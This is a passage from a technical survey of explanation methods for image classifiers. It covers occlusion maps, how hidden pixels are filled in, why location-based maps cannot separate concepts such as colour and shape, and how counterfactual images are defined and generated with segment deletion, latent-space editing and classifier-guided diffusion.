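4. Run the classifier on the completed images and record log p − log(1 − p), where p is the score for the class.
5. Adjust the probabilities to raise this quantity, with a penalty for each pixel that stays visible.
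6. Repeat for 300 batches. The final probabilities are the attribution map.

The search takes about a minute per photograph. Chang and colleagues also tried the opposite search, for the smallest region whose replacement lowers the score, but the resulting maps had more stray spots away from the object. They suspect that lowering a score is too easy, because raising the score of any of the other 999 classes will do it. Adversarial examples can lower a score in the same way, with changes too small for people to notice.

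One study compared six ways to fill the hidden pixels: the average colour, blur, random colours, the average of nearby pixels, a variational autoencoder, and a GAN built for completing pictures. In a test on 1,000 photographs with random pixels hidden, the classifier's score for the correct class stayed highest with the autoencoder and the GAN. Saliency maps made with the GAN also had the smallest share of highlighted pixels outside the object. Some of the maps included relevant surroundings, such as the net around a fish that the classifier had labelled "tench".

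Other tests gave mixed results. In one, Chang and colleagues drew the smallest box around the highlighted pixels and checked whether it matched a box that people had drawn around the object. FIDO failed on 57.0% of images with the GAN and 53.1% with the average colour, whereas a box in the centre of every image failed on only 46.9%. Another test rewards small boxes whose contents the classifier still recognises after enlargement. Lower scores are better, and FIDO scored −0.02 with the GAN and 0.84 with the average colour. The two results are compatible if the classifier needs only part of an object, since a map of that part would be too small to match the human box. In a third test, they replaced highlighted pixels until the classifier's score fell, and the GAN's maps needed the fewest replacements. The same GAN supplied the new pixels, which may have favoured its maps, but the autoencoder's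 maps also did better than those made with average colour, blur or random colours.

### Which model does a generated fill explain?

When a generator fills in a hidden region, the classifier's score depends on both models. If the score stays high, the classifier may not rely on that region, or the generator may have recreated the evidence that was removed.

Picard and colleagues illustrate this with the well-known case of a classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. An accurate map of the classifier highlights the snow. When an investigator hides the snow, the generator fills the gap with more snow based on the rest of the picture, so the score barely changes. When the investigator hides the dog, the generator may fill that gap with snow too, which adds evidence for the label. These scores make the accurate map look wrong. In another example, one map highlighted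 random pixels and another a structured region, but a diffusion model reconstructed nearly the same picture in both cases, so the two maps received identical Deletion scores.

The objection is strong against using generated fill to test what the classifier uses, but weaker against using the conditional average to measure information. If snow surrounds a hidden patch, the patch almost certainly contained snow too, so it added nothing new and the drop should be near zero. To expose the classifier's reliance on snow, an investigator has to replace all of the snow at once with something a generator would rarely choose, such as grass.

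Chang and colleagues accept that their method is only as good as the generator, and expect it to improve as generators do. Better generators will produce fewer visible flaws, but even a perfect one would still fill a removed region next to snow with more snow. Generators similarly influence counterfactual images, where they produce the whole altered picture.

### When the evidence is an empty space

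Handwritten digits in standard collections are white strokes on a black background. A 4 with an open top can be almost identical to a 9 except for the stroke that closes the top of the 9. In such a 4, the empty space at the top rules out a 9.

Occlusion with black can't detect that a classifier depends on a gap that is already black. Replacing the gap's pixels with black returns the same image, so the drop in the classifier's output is f(x) − f(x) = 0 for every classifier. The map would show zero for the gap even if the classifier depended only on the gap.

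Other replacement values do change the image, but by different amounts. In this invented example, the score for "4" is 0.98 before any change.

| Replacement in the gap | What the image becomes | Score for "4" | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | The same 4 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Blur | A 4 with a faint haze between its strokes | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Grey | A 4 with a dim bar across the top | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| White | A 9 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
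| One generated fill | Either a 4 or a 9 | 0.98 or 0.03 | 0 or 0.95 |
| Conditional average | A mixture of 60% 4s and 40% 9s | 0.60 | 0.38 |

A grey patch over the gap lowers the score because it adds what looks like a faint stroke, not because it removes anything. In most photographs that would be an error, but here an added stroke is what distinguishes the two digits. The conditional average is the easiest to interpret, since with the gap hidden a viewer couldn't tell which digit it was. A single generated fill might leave the gap empty and suggest that it doesn't matter, so one sample isn't enough.

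No constant value works for every image, because black hides the importance of dark regions and white hides that of bright ones. An investigator can catch some of these failures by repeating the experiment with a second value and checking whether the map changes.

### A counterfactual image as the replacement value

Medical images pose the same problem as the 4. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, point out that disease can show up as the absence of something. In pressure recordings from the oesophagus, low values can mean that normal contractions are absent. In a chest X-ray of a collapsed lung, the sign may be a missing lung boundary. A replacement value of zero can match the diseased values and hide them.

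They propose using a counterfactual image instead, a version of the same patient's scan without the disease. For the 4, the equivalent would be the matching 9. Their study doesn't use occlusion but Integrated Gradients, a method that also needs a replacement value for every pixel. It moves in small steps from the replacement image b to the real image x and gives each pixel

(x_i − b_i) × the average slope of the score with respect to pixel i along the way.

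The slope is the rate at which the score changes as that pixel changes. If b_i equals x_i, the result is zero, so with a black replacement image, the pixels in the gap of the 4 get a value of zero here too. With the 9 as the replacement image, only the pixels in the gap can get a nonzero value.

Geiger and colleagues produced the disease-free scans with either a variational autoencoder or a diffusion model. They tested both models on oesophageal recordings, chest X-rays and brain scans where the diseased region was known. The table shows the share of each map's total that fell outside that region, so lower is better. The maps in the last two rows use no gradients and are just the real scan minus the disease-free one.

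| Map | Oesophagus | Chest X-ray | Brain scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients from zero | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Integrated Gradients from a blurred scan | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Integrated Gradients from a disease-free scan (autoencoder) | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Integrated Gradients from a disease-free scan (diffusion) | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Plain difference image (autoencoder) | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
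| Plain difference image (diffusion) | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The disease-free scans helped most with the oesophageal recordings, where low values can themselves be the sign of disease. On the chest X-rays they were only slightly better than a blurred scan, and even the best map had 85% of its total outside the diseased region.

The plain difference images did worse than the disease-free replacement scans on every measure but one. The exception was on the oesophageal recordings, where the autoencoder's difference image ranked diseased pixels above the others about as well (0.33 against 0.32). A difference image shows every pixel that the generator changed, including small shifts in brightness that don't affect the classifier. Integrated Gradients multiplies each change by the classifier's sensitivity to it, which removes many of these shifts. Anyone who compares a counterfactual image with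 the original by eye has the same problem, because not all the visible changes affected the score.

Geiger and colleagues also added tumour-shaped objects to healthy brain scans, so that each original scan was the exact counterfactual. When they moved the replacement image away from the original scan and towards zero, the maps became steadily worse. This supports their argument that a closer counterfactual gives a better map, at least if maps are judged by how close they are to the disease.

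Overlap with the disease doesn't measure faithfulness, though. If a classifier relied on a shortcut, a faithful map would lie mostly outside the diseased region and score poorly on these measures. Geiger and colleagues also tried Deletion-style tests, but the results varied with the replacement value, and a map restricted to the diseased region didn't reliably do best. They concluded that such tests don't measure medical relevance and relied on overlap instead. Using a disease-free scan as the replacement can even hide a shortcut. If a classifier recognised collapsed lungs by a hospital's marker in the corner of the X-ray, and the disease-free version left the marker unchanged, Integrated Gradients would give every pixel of the marker a value of zero.

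## Why a place in the image is not a concept

Whatever an investigator puts in the hidden part of an image, each number in an occlusion map still belongs to a region. People who look at such a map often want to know about a property, for example whether a classifier relied on the colour of a fire engine or on its shape. The argument that occlusion can't tell them goes like this:

1. Occlusion intervenes on places in the image.
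2. Many concepts share a place with other concepts, and some, such as lighting, have no place of their own.
3. Covering a place removes every concept in it at once.
4. So the scores of covered images can't show which of those concepts the classifier used.

When two concepts share a region, even the scores for every combination of regions may not reveal the classifier's rule. This is a harder problem than two regions carrying the same evidence, where those scores do reveal the rule, even though a map with one number per region doesn't.

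### Where, not what

Critics often say that attribution maps show which parts of an image a classifier uses but not what it detects in them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) shows two maps for a photograph of a husky, one of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and one of the evidence for "transverse flute". It warns that people who see only the map for the correct class will overestimate its usefulness. In a similar case, *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual* (2020) reports that maps of a chihuahua photograph for two other classes, one of them "tennis ball", were hard to distinguish from the map for "chihuahua". The chihuahua maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a score back through the network, and not from occlusion.

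*Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) points out that an attribution map can't show whether a network recognised a golf ball by its dimples or its spherical shape. The viewer has to guess, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) warns that the guess may not match what the model uses. The maps may also influence the guess. In a user study, *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants who saw attribution maps mentioned legs, tails and bellies as reasons for a label much more often than participants without maps, who more often mentioned colour and background.

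### Two classifiers with identical maps

A constructed example shows that the problem affects every removal-based map. Let v be the visible fraction of an object, from 0 when a mask covers it completely to 1 when it is uncovered. Classifier A scores 0.1 + 0.8v if the object is red and 0.1 otherwise. Classifier B uses the same rule for round objects instead of red ones. The photograph shows a red ball.

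| Image | Score from A (red) | Score from B (round) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole ball visible | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| One quarter covered | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Half covered | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All covered | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ball painted blue | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Ball replaced by a red cube | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The two classifiers agree on every masked version of the photograph, and disagree as soon as someone changes the colour or the shape. As *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) sets out, every removal-based explanation summarises a set function, which here assigns a score to each set S of visible pixels. If E is any such method of summarising, then

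u_A(S) = u_B(S) for every S, and therefore E(u_A) = E(u_B).

If the ball consists of four equal quarters, occlusion and Shapley values give each quarter 0.2 under both classifiers. Listing sufficient sets doesn't distinguish A from B either. If the label requires a score above 0.6, any three of the quarters form a minimal sufficient set for each classifier.

The example assumes that the classifiers treat covered pixels as missing. A fill taken from other photographs has its own colour and shape, so it can make the two drops unequal. Suppose an investigator replaces the whole ball with objects from the data, of which 30% are red and 60% are round. The average score is then 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.34 for A and 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.58 for B, so the drops are 0.56 and 0.32. Neither drop identifies a property, and the two would be equal again if red and round objects were equally common.

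Unlike the maps of A and B, a real network's map may contain indirect hints about the concept it uses. Covering the edge of a ball damages its outline more than covering the middle, whereas any visible piece of a red ball is still red. *Learning Visual Representations for Transfer Learning by Suppressing Texture* (2020) compared a network trained partly on images with reduced texture to one trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The first network's maps spread over a larger area and included the outlines of objects, which the paper interprets as more attention to shape. These were Grad-CAM maps, but a sufficient set could offer a similar hint. If a small patch from the middle of the ball were enough for the label, roundness would be an unlikely reason, but colour and surface texture would both remain possible. The proof shows that classifiers that use different concepts can produce identical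 maps, but not how often this happens.

### Coloured digits

In *Reimagining Anomalies* (2024), Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the red ball example. They trained anomaly detectors, which score how far an image departs from normal examples, on coloured handwritten digits. Red digits and ones of any colour counted as normal. A green seven was therefore an anomaly, and it could become normal by turning red or by turning into a one.

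The attribution maps highlighted the horizontal bar of a seven, the circle of a nine and almost all of an eight, which are the parts that distinguish these digits from a one. They didn't show that the colour was abnormal. In the counterfactual images, one version of each digit became a one, and another kept its shape and became red.

A method called FCDD produced the maps, but occlusion with black patches would have the same limit. Covering the bar of the seven leaves something like a one, so occlusion could find the bar, but no arrangement of black patches turns green strokes red. However, the comparison uses selected examples, and Liznerski and colleagues had trained the generator to produce distinct kinds of change for each anomaly. With one of their detectors, the edited digits sometimes changed both colour and shape when one change would have been enough.

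### Relations, lighting and direction

An object's colour and shape occupy the same place in an image, and a relation between two distant parts is even harder to locate. In *Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination*, White, Ngan and colleagues (2021) built a set of synthetic images whose labels depend partly on such a relation. An image is labelled "diseased" if a large ellipse contains a square and there is also either a small ellipse with a thin outline or a triangle. Covering the square removes both the square and its relation to the large ellipse. A network that had learned "square inside the large ellipse" could therefore give the same score for every mask as one that had learned only "square and large ellipse both present". Moving the square outside the ellipse would distinguish the two networks, because it changes the relation but keeps both parts.

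Lighting is a property of the whole image. Suppose a classifier's score is the average brightness of a photograph, which is divided into nine equal cells, each with a brightness of 0.8. Covering any cell with a grey patch of brightness 0.5 lowers the score by 0.3/9, or about 0.03. The occlusion map is therefore uniform, and it would look the same if the classifier relied equally on a separate detail in each cell. If the patch has a brightness of 0.8, the map is zero everywhere, even though the classifier uses only brightness.

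Chest X-rays are a real example of evidence that isn't confined to one region. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that networks could predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which human experts generally can't do. They divided the images into a 3 × 3 grid. Removing any one patch made little difference to the predictions, and in most cases one patch alone was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole image.

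Removing patches can't establish whether many regions carry the same local sign or the networks respond to something spread across the image. Gichoya and colleagues therefore also changed properties of the whole image. They trained some models on X-rays without fine detail and others on X-rays without coarse structure, and both kinds still did well on badly degraded images. Performance stayed above chance even when they reduced the images to 4 × 4 pixels. These tests show that the information exists at many levels of detail, but not which level a network trained on ordinary X-rays uses.

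Removal works better when the evidence is in a particular part of the image. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* reports that networks could still predict race from heart scans with high accuracy after the heart was removed from the images, and did worse on images cropped tightly around the heart, so most of the evidence lay outside it. Grad-CAM maps highlighted the fat under the skin and image artefacts. But knowing that the fat matters isn't enough to determine whether its thickness or its brightness matters.

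An occlusion map also doesn't show how the direction of a change affects the score. *Explaining in Style* (2021) notes that maps can show which areas to change to affect the output, but not how to change them. One of its examples is a classifier that labels faces as looking old or young. In an invented version, let w be the whiteness of a person's hair, from 0 to 1. One classifier scores "old" as 0.2 + 0.6w, and another scores it as 0.8 − 0.6w. Both score 0.2 when the hair is hidden. For a person with w = 0.5, both score 0.5, so covering the hair lowers both scores by 0.3. If the hair is darkened to w = 0.2, the first score falls to 0.32 and the second rises to 0.68. The drop under occlusion shows that the hair, as it is, supports "old", but not whether darker hair would raise or lower the score.

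### Harradon's argument for a human vocabulary

In *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018) argue that an explanation must be a causal model in terms that people understand. Like Sani and colleagues, they base explanation on interventions.

A network's structure and weights are already a complete causal model of it. Anyone with full access to them can set any neuron to a chosen value and compute the result. Harradon and colleagues accept that this model is technically correct but consider it a poor explanation. It is of little use to tell a user that a certain neuron caused the label "pedestrian", and a user who can change only neurons can't find out how a head affects that label. Harradon and colleagues conclude that the variables in the causal model have to be concepts.

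They also criticise two kinds of attribution map, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation. Grad-CAM uses gradients, which describe a network only over the small range where it is almost linear, and adversarial examples suggest that its behaviour over such small ranges means little to people. Relevance propagation avoids some of these problems, but it doesn't correspond to an explicit intervention.

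Neither criticism applies to occlusion, which is an intervention and makes a large change to the image. The argument about vocabulary applies in part. Anyone can set pixels, like neurons, to chosen values, but a user can't learn the effect of redness by covering and uncovering regions. A head, however, occupies a region, so occlusion can perform the test that Harradon and colleagues themselves describe, which is to remove a head from an image and see whether the network still detects a pedestrian. Their argument therefore counts against occlusion only where a concept doesn't coincide with a region.

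Harradon and colleagues' own method is also partly tied to places in the image. They trained small networks to compress the activity inside a classifier into "feature images", switched these off at random, and estimated the effect on the output. In a pedestrian detector, a feature that seemed to respond to a person's outline had an average effect of 0.097, while one for feet had an average effect of only 0.0007. One feature in a bird classifier seemed to respond to body colour, so the method can pick up more than parts. However, they wanted each feature to occupy a contiguous area, because such features are easier to interpret. They name darkness as a concept that might cause errors, but leave it to future work. Darkness covers the whole picture, so it fits poorly with their preference for contiguous features.

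### The missing contrast class

People who ask why a classifier chose a label often have an alternative in mind. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) distinguish "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?". Fur texture may separate a husky from a shih-tzu but not a dog from a cat. Philosophers call the alternatives to what happened the contrast class, and the particular alternative being asked about the foil.

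White and colleagues object that occlusion, LIME and SHAP have no relevant foil, because they compare a region with an uninformative patch. Covering a fire engine's ladder shows how much the model's score depends on the ladder being in the photograph, but not how the model tells a fire engine from an ambulance.

An investigator can partly repair this by recording the difference between two scores, such as f_fire engine − f_ambulance, for each covered region. Elisha and colleagues use such differences to test maps meant to answer contrastive questions. The differences compare the right two classes, but each is still tied to a place in the image. They also reflect only what is already in the picture. *CX-ToM* (Akula, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a goat that a classifier would label "sheep" if it lost its beard and horns and gained wool. Occlusion can hide the beard and horns, but it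 can't add wool.

Another remedy is to also show an image of the alternative class. *SCOUT* (2020) highlights matching regions in two photographs, for example the throat and bill of a Laysan albatross and of a sooty albatross. A viewer can see that the Laysan has a white throat and a yellow bill and the sooty albatross has black ones. In another pair, the highlighted bill is black and needle-shaped on the green violetear but grey and cone-shaped on the indigo bunting, so the viewer again has to guess whether colour or shape mattered to the classifier.

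### Object-shaped segments

A square patch may cover half a wheel and some road, so one natural solution is to use better regions. LIME already divides the image into segments of similar colour and texture. *Reasoning with trees* (Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman, 2024) builds a hierarchy in which small segments merge into larger ones, such as an eye, then a face, then a whole dog. The method covers each segment that is large enough and passes the importance of larger segments down to the smaller ones inside them. In a photograph of a dog with its owner, this is meant to rank the dog's eyes above the owner's, because the dog's face also matters to the label.

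Changing the regions made a large difference. With one network and 512 photographs of cats and dogs, hiding the regions selected by ordinary occlusion changed the label for 5% of the images, compared with 7% for LIME and 51% for one version of the hierarchy based on visible edges. Hiding everything except the selected regions changed the label for 47% of the images with ordinary occlusion and 11% with that version of the hierarchy.

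Object-shaped segments can isolate concepts that are parts, like "wheel" or "ladder", because covering the segment removes the part and little else. They can't separate the ball's colour from its shape, because even a segment that fits the ball perfectly contains both. Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues also acknowledge that segmentation introduces human bias, which may make a map easier to read but less faithful, so they also tested segments derived from the network's gradients. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) likewise warns that segments can bias explanations.

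A grey mask that fits the ball exactly looks like a grey ball. A network that recognises roundness might give the same score, while one that recognises red would not. The experiment would then separate colour from shape, but only because the mask's outline preserved the shape it was supposed to remove.

### Comparing maps across many images

*Canonical Saliency Maps* (2021) combines occlusion maps from many photographs of faces by projecting each map onto a standard frontal face. The combined map can show, for instance, that a network relies on the area around the eyes across a whole collection. But like a map of one photograph, it can't show whether the network uses the colour or the shape of the eyes, because it still records only location.

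Comparing images that differ in the concept is more useful. Classifier A's score would drop by 0.8 when a red ball is fully covered and by zero when a blue one is, while B's would drop by 0.8 for both. This difference separates the classifiers, but the scores for the uncovered photographs, 0.9 for red and 0.1 for blue in A's case, already do so without a map. The comparison is also observational, so confounding can return. If most red vehicles in a collection have ladders, larger drops for red vehicles might be due to the ladders.

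*Causal Generative Explainers using Counterfactual Inference*, a study of handwritten digits, avoids this by changing one property of the same digit.

The 2024 study uses a generator to make a digit thicker, brighter or more slanted while keeping its style, and computes a SHAP map for each version. The edits separate the concepts, and the sequence of maps shows how the influential regions shift as each property changes.

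### Recolouring a region instead of deleting it

The simplest reply is to paint the ball blue, which distinguishes A from B without a generator and lets the investigator choose the region. This solves the problem for colour, provided that the new colour doesn't take the image so far outside the data distribution that the classifier behaves erratically.

Painting the object blue no longer removes a region, however, because it fails Covert and colleagues' condition that hidden pixels must not affect the score. Blue paint turns a red ball and a red cube into a blue ball and a blue cube, which B scores 0.9 and 0.1 respectively. The test can isolate colour because the shape still affects the score.

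Converting the photograph to shades of grey is a borderline case, because it removes a concept, colour, rather than a place. It keeps the brightness of every pixel, so two photographs that differ only in colour then receive the same score. The limit therefore comes from using regions as the units. Removal can avoid it wherever someone can isolate a concept and delete it, as Fel and colleagues do with concepts inside the network. Colour is unusually easy to delete because each pixel stores it separately. No such operation on the pixel array deletes age, or the relation between a square and an ellipse.

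White and colleagues instead replace segments of the image with the matching segments of a GAN-generated version that belongs to the foil, such as a healthy version of a diseased X-ray. In one X-ray, four segments had to change together before the classifier's label became "healthy". Their fitted equation predicted a disease score of 0.08 for the altered image, and the classifier gave 0.09.

Swapping in a segment from the healthy version supplies the foil that a grey patch lacks. But it fails Covert and colleagues' condition, because the GAN makes the healthy version from the whole original, including the pixels that the swap replaces. Each swap also replaces everything in a segment, so a segment that differs from its healthy counterpart in both brightness and outline gets only one number for both differences.

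## How a counterfactual image is defined and made

In a counterfactual explanation, the altered image is itself the explanation. The definition of "close" to the original largely determines what that image can explain.

### The nearest input with another label

Most later work starts from a definition by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They were writing about automated decisions on people. In their example, a lender rejects an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and the explanation is that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. The ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible. For an image x and a chosen label c′, it is

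the x′ with the smallest distance d(x, x′) among all inputs that the classifier labels c′.

To find it, a computer minimises

λ × (f(x′) − target score)² + d(x, x′)

and raises λ until the score is close enough to the target. Training a network adjusts its weights while the images stay fixed. Here the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

The choice of distance d can determine which counterfactual is found. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. For one student with a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39, the network predicted a result slightly above the mean. They looked for the closest inputs that would have produced a prediction exactly at the mean. With squared differences as the distance, the grade average fell to 1.5 and the exam score barely moved. For another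 student, the same distance produced a grade average of −1.6, which is impossible. When they instead added up absolute differences, each divided by the feature's typical spread, the first student's grade average stayed at 3.1 and the exam score fell to 34.

### Why the nearest image looks unchanged

This model uses three features for each law student, whereas an image has thousands. Suppose a greyscale picture has 100 × 100 = 10,000 pixels, each with a value between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A linear classifier multiplies each pixel's value by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and a constant, and returns "fire engine" if the total is above zero and "ambulance" if it is below. The total for this picture is 1, so the classifier returns "fire engine".

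Now darken every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brighten every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and together they lower it by

10,000 × 0.0001 = 1.

The picture is now on the boundary, and the slightest further step makes the model label it "ambulance". An ordinary image file has 256 levels of brightness, so a change of 0.01 is less than three levels, and nobody would see it. The result is an adversarial example, and it is also the nearest counterfactual if d is the straight-line distance (the square root of the summed squared changes). The table compares it with an edit that people could see.

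| Edit | Pixels changed | Change per pixel | Straight-line distance | Sum of absolute changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel slightly | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| A hundred pixels completely | 100 | 1 | 10 | 100 |

The visible edit is ten times as far from the original image as the invisible edit by straight-line distance. The two are equal by the sum of absolute changes, and the visible edit is smaller only by the number of pixels changed. But a hundred pixels that switch between black and white needn't look like any part of an ambulance. The invisible edit is possible because the image has so many pixels. With only 100 pixels and the same weights, every pixel would have to change by its full range.

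Neural networks have the same weakness, even though they aren't linear. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, point to a standard attack that moves each pixel by a small fixed amount in whichever direction favours the target label. On the linear classifier above, that attack makes exactly the edit in the first row. Wachter and colleagues had already recognised the problem. They call the smallest perturbation that changes an image's label "a counterfactual by a different name", and say that a counterfactual must come from a possible world as well as a close one. They also thought more research was needed before anyone could rely on counterfactual explanations for images.

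The adversarial image shows something true about the classifier, because the label changes, but it doesn't show whether the paint or the ladder mattered.

### Adding a plausible image to the definition

The usual repair is a third condition. Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFlow*, use a definition in which x′ must be near x, must receive the label c′, and must satisfy

q_c′(x′) ≥ ε,

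where q_c′(x′) is the probability density of x′ among images of the target class and ε is a small threshold. Oueslati and colleagues call the three conditions proximity, validity and plausibility.

The density must be that of the target class. The adversarial picture above is a realistic picture of a fire engine, so a rule requiring only realism would accept it. The condition excludes it because it is extremely improbable as a picture of an ambulance.

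The same condition can exclude useful evidence, such as the earlier "smiling" counterfactual that only made a watermark more opaque. Sevellec and colleagues reduce this risk by sorting their training images by the classifier's labels instead of the true ones, so a face the classifier wrongly labels "smiling" counts as an example of that class.

Nobody can compute q_c′ for photographs, so in practice a generator replaces it, and the condition becomes that this generator is likely to produce the image. Another way to avoid adversarial edits is to smooth the classifier or train it to resist them, but the explanation then applies to a modified classifier.

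"Near" can also be measured in several ways. Pixel distance is easy to compute but matches perception badly. Shifting a photograph one pixel to the left can change almost every pixel value without changing anything a viewer would notice. A perceptual distance compares a trained network's internal responses to the two images, which makes it less sensitive to such shifts. For faces, researchers also count the attributes, such as glasses or a beard, that differ between the original and the edit. A slight change of lighting across a face produces a large pixel distance but changes no attributes, while adding a small earring changes an attribute but few pixels.

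### Deleting segments until the label changes

The simplest construction only takes things away. *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual* introduces a method called SEDC, which divides an image into segments and looks for an irreducible set: removing the whole set changes the label, but removing only part of it doesn't. This is a minimal version of the necessary sets that Kelly and Chockler define. The search works as follows:

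1. Replace each segment on its own, for example with the image's average colour, and run the classifier.
2. If one of these removals changes the label, stop.
3. Otherwise, take the set whose removal lowered the score most and try adding each of the other segments to it.
4. Repeat until a set changes the label.

A photograph of a chihuahua was divided into 37 segments. Replacing two segments near the nose changed the model's label to "French bulldog". Finding that pair took at least 37 runs of the model with one segment replaced and 36 with two. The search also selected the nose when the image was divided and the gaps were filled in other ways.

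The search can target a particular label by choosing the removals that most raise that label's score relative to the current label's score. For a photograph labelled "military uniform", the search for "suit" removed the name tag, the medal ribbons and the buttons. The search for "bow tie" removed the ribbons and a button but left the bow tie in place.

A ranking of segments doesn't provide this information. For 100 photographs of cats, the study removed as many top-ranked segments from LIME and SHAP maps as SEDC had needed to change the label. This changed the label for 48.7% of the LIME explanations and 61.9% of the SHAP explanations, so removing the top-ranked segments often isn't enough. SEDC's figure of 100% follows from its stopping rule and isn't evidence of a better map.

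Deletion can't add anything, which limits the labels it can reach. For example, removing parts of a fire engine won't produce the markings of an ambulance. The study applied SEDC to 2,121 misclassified photographs, with the correct label as the target, and reached that label within 15 seconds for 86% of them. In one failure, the search removed everything except a computer mouse, and the label still didn't become "mouse". The altered image also has blank patches, so it fails the plausibility condition and has all the problems of replacement values.

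### Pasting in regions from another image

New content can come from a real photograph of the other class. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) start with the image to be explained, I, and a "distractor" image I′ that the classifier labels c′. They look for the smallest number of regions they must copy from I′ into I to change its label to c′.

They copy regions inside the network, not in the picture. One of the network's later layers represents an image as a grid of cells, each a list of numbers that describes one area. For their bird classifier the grid has 7 × 7 = 49 cells. If F(I) is the grid for image I, the edited grid is

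F* = (1 − a) ∘ F(I) + a ∘ P F(I′).

Here a has a 1 for every cell to be replaced and a 0 for every cell to be kept, ∘ multiplies cell by cell, and P rearranges the distractor's cells so that any of them can go anywhere. The aim is to reach the label c′ with as few 1s as possible. There are too many combinations to check, so the method makes one replacement at a time:

1. Try replacing each cell of I with each cell of I′, which takes 49 × 49 = 2,401 trials for the birds.
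2. Keep the replacement that raises the score for c′ most.
3. Repeat with the remaining cells until c′ scores higher than the original label.

Changing the predicted class of a handwritten digit took an average of 2.67 cell replacements on a grid of 16 cells, and Sanskrit characters took 1.46. Birds took 7.4 when the target species was chosen at random and 5.3 when it was a similar species. Unlike deletion, copying cells from another image can fill an empty space. In one example, replacing blank background with the left-hand stroke of a real 4 moved a digit towards "4".

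Which cell of the original bird image is most important depends on the distractor image. Two distractor photographs of the same species gave the same cell 78% of the time, compared with 42% for photographs of two different species. A contrastive explanation should change with the species, since a bird may differ from a cormorant in its beak and from a blackbird in its wing. But it should not change with the choice of photograph, as it did in 22% of the same-species comparisons.

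The copied regions lay on the bird in 97% of cases, but they matched the same body part in both birds only 20% of the time. In one failure, the long legs of one bird replaced the head of the other. Goyal, Wu and colleagues used highlighted pairs of birds to teach people the species. They also paste the regions together as pictures, but only as illustrations. The replacement that changed the label took place in the grid, so the classifier might label the pasted picture differently.

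### Moving through a generator's latent space

A generator produces the whole picture at once, which avoids visible seams. Its input is a short list of numbers called a code, and the set of all possible codes is its latent space. An encoder finds a code from which the generator can reproduce the photograph, and a search then alters the code until the classifier gives the generated image another label. Small changes to the code tend to alter the image in visible, realistic ways, such as widening a mouth.

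A generator that knows nothing about the classifier may omit what the classifier uses. A GAN trained on photographs of the retina, for instance, might not draw the fine signs of disease. *Explaining in Style* therefore trains the GAN with the classifier in the loop. The generator receives the classifier's scores along with the code, and training penalises it if the classifier scores the rebuilt image differently from the original. A search called AttFind then looks for the numbers in the code that matter:

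1. Take a set of images that don't have the target label, and shift each number in their codes up and down.
2. Select the number and direction that raise the target score most on average.
3. Set aside the images for which this shift alone had a large effect.
4. Repeat with the remaining images.

For a classifier of cats and dogs, the selected numbers controlled features such as an open or closed mouth, the shape of the eyes, and pointed or dropped ears. The numbers have no names, so a person has to name them by looking at the edited images. To explain one photograph, the method can show the shifts that most influence its label separately or combine them until the label changes. Earlier methods of this kind changed all the relevant properties together, so a viewer couldn't tell whether the ears or the mouth had affected the label.

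A photograph rebuilt from a code never matches the original exactly, and a viewer may mistake a reconstruction error for part of the explanation. Sevellec and colleagues make a similar criticism of C3LT, a method that learns paths between classes in latent space. C3LT also needs a separate set of models for every pair of classes, which means 45 sets for the ten digits and 499,500 for the thousand classes of ImageNet.

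### Diffusion guided by the classifier

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, avoid the code by starting from the photograph itself. Their method, DiME, adds some noise to it and then removes the noise in a way that favours the target label. The noisy image at step t is

z_t = √α_t × x + √(1 − α_t) × noise,

where α_t falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as t increases. A moderate amount of noise hides fine detail but leaves the general layout, so the model has room to redraw a mouth without inventing a new face.

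The classifier's gradient shows which pixel changes would raise the target score. But the classifier learned from clean images, and its gradient on a noisy one is unreliable. DiME therefore keeps a clean version alongside the noisy one:

1. Add noise to the photograph up to step 60 of 200.
2. Compute the gradient on the current clean image, which at the start is the original photograph. The gradient combines the target score with the perceptual distance from the original and, with a very small weight, the distance in pixels.
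3. Remove one step of noise from the noisy image, and shift the result in the direction that the gradient indicates.
4. From there, remove all the remaining noise without any guidance, to get a new clean image.
5. Return to step 2, and continue until the noisy image has no noise left.
6. If the label hasn't changed, start again with more weight on the target score. After three weights, count the attempt as a failure.

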